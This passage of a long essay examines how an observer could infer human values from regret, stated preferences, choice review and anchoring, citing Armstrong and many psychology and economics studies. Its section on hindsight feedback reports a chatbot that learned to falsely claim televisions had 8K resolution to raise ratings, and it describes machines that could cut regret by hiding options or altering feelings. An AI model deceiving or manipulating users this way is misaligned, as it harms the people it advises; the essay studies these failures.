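| Rational | −5 | 1 | −1 | Wants the phone, tries to lie and succeeds |
| Anti-rational | 5 | −1 | 1 | Wants the sword, tries to lie and fails |
| Anti-rational | −5 | −1 | 1 | Wants the phone, tries to be honest and fails |

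Under the regret assumption, someone who is unhappy with the phone would rather have had the sword, so α ≥ 0. This rules out the two readings in which the person wants the phone. It still allows an odd reading in which the person loves the sword, tries to hide it, and blurts out the truth every time. A helper who accepted this reading would hand over the sword, but might also tell the giver that the present was a disappointment, to help the person hide their feelings.

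Adding an earlier decision helps distinguish a rational person from an anti-rational one. Suppose the person can first raise the chance of getting the sword from 50 to 80 per cent, or lower it to 20. If α = 5, raising it is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so a rational person raises it and an anti-rational person lowers it. A person who raises it cannot be anti-rational about everything. They could still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them, but a program for that planner needs extra code to switch between the two, so a simplicity prior makes it less likely. Armstrong adds that if people's actions keep matching their stated wishes in many versions of the experiment, they are most likely rational.

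Simplicity alone could not distinguish a planner-reward pair from its negative, but the regret assumption does so by fixing the sign of α. However, the example allows only planners that are rational or anti-rational about each decision. A planner that ignores its reward, pursuing and praising the sword whatever the person wanted, is also simple and consistent with α ≥ 0. The assumption therefore determines which gift the person prefers but reveals less about how the person reasons.

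### Politeness, and people who regret everything or nothing

Suppose the gift comes from a beloved but formal relative, and the person cares about being polite. With β = 3, γ = 1 and δ = −1, β + δ = 2, so a rational person says "happy" after receiving the phone as well. An observer who took the words at face value would think the person was content with either gift.

Armstrong accepts that regret has to be read in context, including whether the person is speaking privately, who is listening and whether the regret is really about the gift. But every exception makes the assumption more complicated. Without a detailed account of when regret is genuine, the observer again has to separate preferences from complex noise and bias, and can't do so by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong suggests looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, or asking people which expressions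 of regret are genuine, though this also assumes that their answers are right.

A commenter on his post imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which someone regrets every choice. If the diner regrets whichever dish he eats, cake or fruit, his regrets imply that he prefers each to the other. Such regrets reflect his temperament and can't show which dish he prefers.

Some people have the opposite condition. *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region behind the forehead and above the eyes. In each round, participants chose one of two wheels of fortune and won or lost 50 or 200 French francs. Sometimes they saw only their own wheel stop, and sometimes both. They then rated their feelings from −50 (extremely sad) to 50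 (extremely happy).

Healthy participants felt very bad about losing 50 francs if the other wheel had won 200, but didn't mind losing 50 if the other wheel had lost 200. Even winning 50 could make them unhappy if the other wheel had won more. The other wheel made no difference to the patients' ratings. The patients were happier when they won than when they lost, so they had preferences, but an observer who relied on regret to detect preferences would have missed them. Over the game, the patients lost an average of 110 francs, while the healthy participants gained 367.

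Only five patients were studied, but three others with frontal damage outside this region reported normal regret, which suggests that the effect is specific to this region. The review *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases* found only four studies of brain lesions and imagined alternatives, and their results are consistent with this finding.

A person could also lack regret on principle. McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, discusses the philosopher Bittner's view that regret only adds a second misery to the original mistake. Bittner's fully reasonable person admits errors and moves on without pain. An observer would have to learn about this person's wants and mistakes from what they admit, because they feel no regret.

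### Bad luck and bad decisions

The proposal is most valuable if regret about a decision reveals an error in reasoning. But the healthy gamblers regretted results they could not have foreseen. When the other wheel stopped at 200, their regret showed that they would rather have had 200 francs, but not that they had chosen badly.

People also let luck affect how they judge others' decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions. Seven of the eight students asked about it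 afterwards said outcomes should not count, but their own ratings still showed the bias.

A further experiment by Baron and Hershey used gambles, so that nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost but only 9.3 when it would have won, even though he had good reason to take the sure money.

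The original samples were small, but the effect has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, a large difference. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations. These participants were judging strangers, but people are probably not much better at separating luck from judgement when they have to live with the result.

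McQueen proposes that people should reject regret about a decision if the decision was justified by the reasons available to them and the values they held at the time. This rule would filter out regret that comes from bad luck. In one example, Sam, who loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and gets sick. She had no way of knowing the dish would make her sick, so she should not reproach herself. In another, David knows that alcohol makes him tell long, loud stories, but he orders a strong cocktail on a first date to make a good impression. He should accept his regret because he already knew enough to choose better.

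An observer who counts only regrets like David's as signs of faulty reasoning must already know what David valued and believed when he ordered the cocktail, which is what the regret was supposed to reveal. This rule is more useful to David himself, who may remember what he was thinking.

Values also change. McQueen describes Kim, a 48-year-old banker who now wishes she had become an environmental activist. She loved finance at 25, so her regret is good evidence of what she wants now but poor evidence of what she wanted then. An observer who used it to infer the younger Kim's reward function would wrongly conclude that she had spent years choosing against her own wishes.

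People can feel regret without having made an error. McQueen also discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams thinks we would doubt a driver who felt no special regret, while McQueen thinks the driver should try to reject this regret. Either way, many drivers would feel it, and an observer would be wrong to treat it as a sign of bad driving.

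### Regret at different distances

What people regret may also depend on when someone asks them. In a scenario by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr George moves his shares to another company and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had left them alone. Mr Paul considers moving his shares, decides against it and misses out on $1,200. Although both lose the same amount, 92 per cent of respondents thought George would feel more regret.

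*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) found that people looking back on their lives mostly regret what they did not do. In a telephone survey, 45 of 60 adults said this. When 77 people described their biggest regrets in interviews and questionnaires, 63 per cent of the regrets about things within their control were about failures to act, such as neglecting their education.

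To test whether time explains the difference, Gilovich and Medvec told 80 students about two dissatisfied undergraduates, one who changes university and one who stays. Both later wish they had done the opposite. Seventy-six per cent of the students thought the one who moved would feel more regret at first, but 64 per cent thought the one who stayed would feel more in the long run. Gilovich and Medvec then asked 32 adults about their own regrets. Over the past week, 53 per cent most regretted something they had done, but over their whole lives, 84 per cent most regretted something they had not done.

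Gilovich and Medvec suggest several reasons why regret over inaction tends to outlast regret over action. People can often repair what they did, for example by leaving a bad job. The fears that held them back seem smaller with time, so they struggle to understand why they didn't act. And the bad consequences of an action are limited, but people can keep imagining more good things that might have followed from a missed chance. If so, people with a lifelong regret are comparing their real life with an increasingly idealised one, and the strength of the regret is a poor guide to how much reward they lost.

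The evidence for a reversal over time is weaker than the evidence that lifelong regrets are mostly about inaction. FORRT's replication database entry, *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, lists a 2022 replication by Yeung and Feldman that found weaker versions of the pattern in the survey and both scenario experiments, but did not find it in the study comparing people's own regrets from the past week and from their whole lives. Richardson and Gilovich (2023) report a further replication in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, though Gilovich also ran the original studies.

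Kahneman objected that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and do not trouble people much. He then joined the original researchers, Gilovich and Medvec, for three studies of the emotions involved. They reported in *Varieties of regret* that regretted actions mainly bring up "hot" emotions such as anger. So an observer who weighs regrets by how much they hurt may rank a person's preferences differently from one who counts how often each regret comes up.

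*Repenting Hyperopia*, a consumer research paper, found that thinking about long-term regrets pushes people towards leisure, luxury and indulgence. A diner may regret eating cake half an hour after dinner, but at eighty he may regret all the cake he turned down. Deciding which regret shows what he wanted takes another normative assumption.

People often predict their regret badly, so an observer can't reliably avoid the wait by asking the diner what he expects to regret. Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, found that underground passengers expected to feel much worse about narrowly missing a train than about missing it by a wide margin. But passengers who had narrowly missed one reported no more regret than those who had missed one by a wide margin. A laboratory pricing contest gave the same result. The researchers concluded that people who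 pay to avoid future regret may be buying emotional insurance they don't need.

People can also underestimate how much regret they will feel. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, pointed out that the losers in the contest had received a consolation prize, which may have softened the loss. They ran a similar contest without one and asked students to mark their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. Students who narrowly lost marked 145.5 millimetres on average, compared with 104.4 for students who only imagined narrowly losing. In a card game afterwards, 78 per cent of the real losers declined to risk their winnings on one more card, compared with 33 per cent of those who had imagined losing.

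However, Fernandez-Duque and Landers excluded 12 of the 30 students who had narrowly lost, because those students doubted that the games were genuine. The excluded students reported less regret, and including them would have lowered the average to about 125. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people overestimated how much they would regret a failed negotiation but slightly underestimated their regret about course marks. Because people err in both directions, an observer cannot correct predicted regret simply by scaling it down.

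### Machines that minimise regret

Armstrong warns that relying only on the assumption that regret shows what people wanted could produce a machine that simply minimises regret. A machine that treats the diner's regret as evidence learns that he would rather have fruit and helps him get it, but one that aims only to minimise his regret has easier ways to do so without getting him fruit.

One way to reduce regret is to hide the alternatives. Camille and colleagues' healthy participants felt worse about missing 200 francs when they could see that the other wheel had won it. But they earned 297 francs in the rounds where they saw both wheels' results and only 69 in the rounds where they saw one. Hiding the second result would have spared them some regret, but it would also have deprived them of information that seems to have helped them choose.

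Another way to reduce regret is to take away the choice. People seldom regret what they could not control. Only 10 of the 213 regrets that Gilovich and Medvec collected were about such events. Diners might therefore express fewer regrets if a canteen assigned dinners by lottery, even if everyone got the wrong dish.

A machine could even alter people's regret directly. *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* reports that passing a weak electric current through the scalp over the left orbitofrontal cortex changed people's regret. Armstrong proposes balancing regret against other normative assumptions, so that a machine cannot succeed by suppressing one signal.

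### Feedback after the consequences

Developers of AI systems face a practical version of this question in choosing when to ask people for feedback. In RLHF, people usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. If the answer is advice, they have to guess how following it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a system for making people too optimistic. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge the answer.

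Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable one is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. A particular set has only a 10 per cent chance of being suitable, but a chatbot's sales pitch convinces the shopper that the chance is 90 per cent. The two ways of valuing the purchase are then:

foresight value = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

hindsight value = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

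The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the shopper believes, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the shopper to a better decision.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between pairs of conversations. When it judged the shopping conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's true utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. When the larger model judged the conversations after seeing the simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility rose together.

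The researchers then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, talked to one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
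|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they knew what they had bought. On average, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, which had a utility of 0.

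This is good evidence for trusting people's later judgement when they were missing information at the time, especially if someone had a reason to mislead them. Outcome bias is also less of a problem here than when judging a single decision. A customer may blame a chatbot for bad luck, but over thousands of conversations good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, and better advice should still get better ratings. An observer who has only a few of one diner's regrets cannot rely on this averaging.

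The test was also easier than the diner's case in two ways. The researchers told participants what to want, so nobody had to infer it. And people who bought nothing got no further information, so the second rating could not capture regret about missing a good purchase. Gilovich and Medvec found that this kind of regret was the most common when people looked back on their lives.

Simulated hindsight also depends on the simulator, or world model. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the chatbot no reason to deceive, because the chatbot's sales pitch doesn't affect them. But these errors can still make the feedback wrong. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examined world models that developers refine by asking a judge which of two outcomes is more realistic. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage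 points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred. In one example, a robot then refused to make safe pushes. Training on actual outcomes moved at most 1.4 points.

Real outcomes avoid this problem, but they take time. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to make forecasts using past events whose results are already known. It hides everything that happened after the forecast date from the model, then rewards the model according to what happened. This works for events with a clear result, which excludes questions such as whether someone was right to want a dinner.

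Another approach is to predict people's later reactions. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) describes a system that predicted users' next feedback in recorded conversations with 75 per cent accuracy. It warns that this accuracy may not be enough to optimise new answers safely, because the predictions may become less accurate as the answers change, and it recommends a final check with real people.

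Hindsight helps most when the person learns something they needed to know, as when a shopper discovers that the television they bought lacks 8K resolution. A diner who regrets a slice of cake half an hour after eating it knew all along what he was eating. He may have remembered what he really wanted, or he may no longer be hungry.

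## Asking people what they value

The diner's friends could ask him. If he says that he would rather eat fruit but can't resist cake once he sees it, most of them would believe him and hide the cake. They would be making the normative assumption that certain statements, made in certain circumstances, are true reports of what the speaker values. Expressions of regret are one such kind of statement, and in *Normative assumptions* Armstrong asks why an observer should use only those, rather than everything people say about their values.

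The diner's sentence describes both a reward function (fruit above cake) and a planner (sweet food in reach wins). An observer could not have separated the two by watching him eat for years. Asking also takes little effort, so an observer can ask about thousands of cases without building mazes or canteens. And people can talk about situations in which their behaviour would reveal nothing. The diner can say what treatment he would want if he were unconscious and unable to act.

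Speech is still behaviour, however, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it. The answers the diner would give to questions are part of his policy, and any reward function fits them as well as it fits his dinners. The observer can favour one reading only by assuming that the answers are true, and has to decide how much weight to give that assumption. For example, an observer might count a private remark to a friend as nine-to-one evidence for the reading that makes it true, using a ratio that the observer has chosen rather than learned from the diner.

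### Labelled lies

People lie, mislead and hold mistaken opinions about themselves, so nobody would count every statement nine to one. As a fix, Armstrong considers collecting a large database of statements, having people label the lies and half-truths, and training a program to discount similar ones. But the labels are human statements too. If a man says "I am not racist" and then adds that he was telling the truth, the second statement is no more reliable than the first. If other people do the labelling, their biases affect how the program assesses his. Another group could check the labels, but then someone would have to check that group.

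A small calculation shows why more layers don't help. Suppose that 90 per cent of statements are true, and that labellers judge 90 per cent of statements correctly, whether true or false. They will label as true

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent

of the statements. Now suppose that only 10 per cent of statements are true and labellers are right only 10 per cent of the time. The share labelled true is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, which is again 82 per cent. In the first case, a statement labelled true has a 99 per cent chance of being true, and in the second it has a 1 per cent chance. Adding people who check the labels leaves the same ambiguity, because they could also be right 90 per cent of the time or wrong 90 per cent of the time.

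Nobody believes the second story, or that the diner is anti-rational. A more likely problem is that speakers and labellers share a flattering mistake. If most people in a town wrongly think they are generous, and they label one another's statements, the labels will agree with the statements and both will be wrong.

Armstrong describes the whole approach as a procedure he calls P. It takes a large number of human statements about values, selected by some criteria, along with statements about those statements. It then applies machine learning with some form of regularisation, which is a penalty for fitting every quirk in the data. He then asks whether anyone would be comfortable with P as the definition of human values.

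Armstrong asks about using P to define human values, and this matters because P's output could then not be wrong, whatever selection criteria and penalty its designers had chosen. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high, by contrast, is wrong because a person's weight does not depend on what the scale shows. With a strong penalty, P might count one man's sincere but unusual wish as noise, and by definition he would then not have that wish. Armstrong thinks P would not be useless, but he expects it to fail hideously in some extreme cases.

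He doesn't conclude that machines should stop learning from what people say. He points out that everything developers train a machine on is a human answer of some sort, since people supply the data, write the labels and judge the results. But some ways of arranging the answers work better than others, and he prefers to start with emotions and the stories people tell about themselves.

### Lies that show

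*Using lying to detect human values*, another of Armstrong's proposals, starts from the familiar case of someone who claims a value they plainly don't hold and gives themselves away with a grimace or a hesitation. This would be puzzling if nobody could check a person's values even in principle, because the liar would have no reason to look nervous.

Armstrong explains this by proposing that people carry a model of their own values, and that this model defines those values. Evolution reused the model for interpreting other people, so people tend to agree about one another's wants and mistakes. The model also makes a person's own values feel like facts to them, so lying about those values triggers the same responses as lying about where they were last night.

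A machine could exploit this by first learning to detect lies about facts. It could then apply what it had learned to a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences, and give less weight to those that looked like lies. The first step partly avoids the regress, because a receipt or a camera can show that someone lied about having paid for the cake, without relying on anyone's opinion of their honesty.

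The second step depends on a normative assumption, which Armstrong states openly, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. This can't be tested in the ordinary way, because measuring the detector's accuracy on values would require a set of value statements already known to be lies, and there is no record to check that would show someone lied about preferring fruit. People make the same assumption without noticing when they judge that someone is lying about a preference. If a diner hesitates before praising the melon, they take it as a sign of lying, just as they would if he hesitated before denying that he had eaten the last slice of cake, though he might only be embarrassed to care so much about melon.

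Readers of the post raised a more damaging problem. One had often seen people claim values that their behaviour contradicted, but thought most of them sincerely believed that they were kind or loved animals and didn't notice when they acted otherwise. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag these claims. Another reader gave the example of someone who wants to go to bed on time and also wants to play video games. That person could honestly report both desires, and a lie detector wouldn't show which should take priority.

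A third comment suggests asking better questions. An observer learns very little from "I value animals" but more from "I value animals more than economic growth", which rules out some preferences. Such comparisons are also harder for the speaker, who may never have weighed the two before.

### Sincere answers that change

Sincere answers can also depend on how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Schuman and Ludwig (1983) as evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions are merely reordered. They also cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. Their point is that how behaviour is divided into wants and mistakes depends on who divides it. This therefore also holds when people divide up their own behaviour, so an observer can't simply adopt the diner's account of himself.

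One could reply that a person who gives two different answers can look at both and decide between them. Economists and psychologists have tried this with choices that break rules of consistency. A common argument for such rules is the money pump, in which someone who prefers cake to fruit, fruit to yoghurt and yoghurt to cake pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original dish and less money. But a commenter on *Normative assumptions* observed that this person might enjoy the swapping, and so be paying for something they value. Whether an inconsistent choice is a mistake depends on what the person cares about, so the experimenters asked the people who had made the choices.

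### The Allais paradox

The most studied case is a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. In its best-known version, each option is a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $5 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
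| Option D | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D pays far more. These choices conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so the theory implies that they should not affect the choice. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

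Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, reversed one of his own choices after thinking this through, and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought a careful person could reasonably give extra weight to certainty. If choosing both A and D is a mistake, an observer should help the person choose consistently, but if it isn't, the observer's theory of rationality is wrong about this person.

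Mongin (2019) traces early attempts to settle the question by asking people. In 1968, MacCrimmon gave 38 business people choices of this kind, showed them written arguments for each side, and then interviewed them. They moved towards expected utility theory. But an interviewer who tries only to explain an argument may persuade people of it, so in 1974 Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Before that round, people who had followed the theory read an argument in the style of Allais, and people who had broken it read one in the style of Savage. Afterwards, 17 of 29 participants chose as Allais would.

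Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order with 39 other people, who rated the arguments before choosing. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices clearly followed the theory, so an observer would draw opposite conclusions from the two. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments. MacCrimmon and Larsson found a similar mismatch in a 1979 study of 19 people. In one set of problems, ten participants always chose as the theory requires, yet on average they rated its rules below a rule that favours certainty.

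These samples are tiny. MacCrimmon and Larsson also reported averages, but Mongin wanted to know which individuals' choices followed the rules they approved.

### Changing the choice or the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested 110 people, mostly students, with real money. The participants first considered six rules of consistency in the abstract, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. Under one rule, someone who picks cake from cake, fruit and yoghurt should also pick cake when the yoghurt is gone. Transitivity rules out the circle of swaps in the money pump. Dominance requires choosing the lottery with the better chances of winning at every level of prize. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options does not change which is better. Allais's choices break this rule.

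For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves, knowing that their pay might depend on this decision. About 85 per cent let the rule determine their choices. Only about 11 per cent did so for deliberately silly rules that required the opposite, which suggests that people were not just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them.

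Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't endorsed it. This difference could easily be due to chance. Whether people said they wanted to follow a rule therefore didn't predict whether they followed it.

Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. The researchers also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which focused on independence and its opposite. In the table, the few remaining cases are those in which people changed their choices and dropped the rule, or changed their choices but still broke it.

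| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an unchosen option | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Silly opposites of the rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

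Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as cases in which people recognised a mistaken choice, though they do not claim that breaking these rules is always a mistake. In the laboratory, the comparison with the silly rules supports their interpretation, because people who resolved a conflict usually kept a sensible rule and dropped a silly one.

The online results are much less favourable. People changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence exactly as often as to fit independence itself. The researchers attribute this to lower attention and noisier answers, which is plausible. But the result means that a person who revises a choice to match a rule may not have seen anything wrong with the choice. Online participants with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices in 36 per cent of conflicts over independence and dropped the rule in 17 per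 cent. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. One possible reason is that people rely on a rule when they find a decision hard.

### How the review shapes the verdict

Two newer studies suggest that the original figures overstate how often people see their choices as mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and repeated the experiment with 451 people for one rule, about removing an unchosen option. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, the rule they retested and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated rules, even after someone points it out.

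Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the review itself. They suspected that the silly rules had made the sensible ones look better, and that participants had never seen a good reason to break a rule. They removed the silly rules, called the others "choice assistants", and displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each option would pay on the same draw. Here is one of their pairs:

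| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so dominance requires choosing the first. But someone who takes the first and draws number 90 gets nothing, knowing that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to take the second, and 42 per cent of the 90 people in the older study that supplied the example did.

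Herweg and colleagues also let participants review all of their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had endorsed or broken it. The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules. Endorsement averaged 61 per cent, much lower than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study. Only 40 per cent endorsed a rule close to independence that 82 per cent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had accepted. About a quarter of the results were violations that the researchers could classify clearly. People eventually endorsed the rule and corrected their choices in 30 per cent of these violations, and rejected the rule and went on breaking it in the rest, which the researchers count as intentional. The two outcomes were about equally common only for dominance.

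That classification may overstate how deliberate people are. Someone who prefers to make their own choices, and can't be bothered to revisit them, would reject the rule, leave their choices unchanged and count as a deliberate rule-breaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck would not have reviewed that person's choices, because they reviewed only conflicts with endorsed rules. Mongin raises the same worry about any experiment that treats an unchanged choice as a considered one, and suggests using new problems in the second round so that people have to apply their reasons again.

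Herweg and colleagues also describe recent work by Humphrey and Kruse, who gave people arguments about their particular choices instead of abstract rules. These participants, like many of Slovic and Tversky's, often kept the choices that violated the theory.

### Whether reviewing ends the regress

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that choices made at the review better reflect what people want, because people then know more about what the rules imply. This is reasonable when someone failed to notice a conflict, but it is still a normative assumption. The revised choice is also behaviour, and a person could have chosen well the first time and then been swayed by a neat diagram.

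The premise also doesn't specify which kind of review to trust. A researcher has to decide whether to show people abstract rules or particular arguments, whether to make regret visible, and when to stop. Participants left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40 per cent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a version where refusing a rule cost $1 and people had more conflicts to review, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent. These decisions serve the same purpose as the selection criteria in Armstrong's procedure P, and the experiments show that they can change the result.

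Even a perfect review would test only whether a person's choices are consistent. Someone who ranks cake above fruit and fruit above yoghurt satisfies transitivity, and so does someone with the reverse ranking. An observer who suspected the first person of being anti-rational could watch them remove every inconsistency and still not know whether they liked cake most or least.

Reviewing does not end the regress, but it rests on a better assumption than Procedure P does. Procedure P requires an observer to trust many people's labels on many people's statements. In a review, one person considers one conflict with both sides in view, and the observer has to assume only that their judgement is then better than before. Nielsen and Rehbeck, and also Bayle and colleagues, found that people tend to correct choices that break the rule about removing an unchosen option. Herweg and colleagues did not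 test that rule. On transitivity, the newer studies disagree.

The diner's friends could do the same by showing him a list of his last 30 dinners, all cake, and his statement that he would rather eat fruit. If he changes his order or takes back the statement, they have an answer that most people would accept. But he may agree that the list is odd and change neither, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did in more than a third of their conflicts.

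## Emotions and personal narratives as evidence

A review of the diner's dinners can only find choices that conflict with one another. But an influence that nobody thinks should matter can shift all of a person's choices together without creating any conflict. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, which sold for about $70 on average, without mentioning the prices. Students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device decided which of the two answers would count, and students knew they might really buy one of the products.

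| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with the highest numbers offered between two and three and a half times as much as those with the lowest. Yet nearly all of them valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this with the example of a buyer whose number ends in 25. She has only a vague idea of what the wines are worth to her, and agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. To be consistent, she must then price the rare bottle above $25. She would have nothing to correct in a review like Nielsen and Rehbeck's, because she made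 her later choices fit the first.

To rule out the possibility that the students simply didn't know enough about keyboards, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would repeat the experience for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents, then had everyone set the payment they would require to hear it again. The first group asked for 39.8 cents on average and the second for 59.6, although both knew exactly what they were pricing. In three later studies, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people sometimes had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample.

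Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, defended the original paper. Its analysis of the paper's p-values suggested that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the results. The blog also cites successful repeats of the first experiment in one of its authors' classes. Anchoring is probably real, but the threefold differences may not be typical.

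### Bias in one room, preference in another

Almost everyone calls the effect a bias, whatever its size. To understand why, Armstrong imagines two variations in *Normative assumptions*. In one, the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead of mentioning a number. Armstrong would bet that some people pay more after a compliment. In the other, the seller does the same, but the buyer knows that the whole exchange, including the price they pay, will be broadcast to the world.

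Suppose the price moves from $10 to $30 in all three versions. Armstrong would call the shift a bias when a random number causes it, perfectly rational when a public insult or compliment does, and something in between when the insult is private. A helper shopping for someone whose social security number shifted the price should therefore ignore the number, but should perhaps find another seller if the person was insulted on television.

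The behaviour doesn't justify treating the cases differently, because either a preference or a bias could explain all three. Armstrong's explanation is that much of what people call rationality is logic plus a theory of which situations are the same in every way that matters. Logic requires someone who prefers cereal to curry to keep preferring it in the same situation. But nobody objects if that person eats cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because people accept that time and appetite matter. They don't think the digits of a social security number matter, so they see a choice that changes with them as a mistake.

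The commenter who said that a money pump might be rational for someone who enjoyed the trades applied the same reasoning to anchoring. A person who loved being anchored might pay extra for it. Conversely, an observer who didn't know that someone enjoyed a product could watch them buy it repeatedly and mistakenly conclude that a seller was pumping them for money. The commenter concluded that telling biases from values requires an account of the sorts of things people care about.

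Armstrong's account relies on emotions and on narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and others. These stories feature a few complex emotions and preferences, such as shame, joy and doubt, that each apply to many situations. People tend to dismiss a small, isolated preference as a quirk or compulsion that they could lose without becoming someone else. A fondness for paying prices that match one's social security number would be such a preference. The classroom also contains nothing to provoke strong feelings, so nothing in the story except the wine itself could motivate the shift in price. An insult would involve the person's pride, and a broadcast would also expose them to the judgement of everyone watching.

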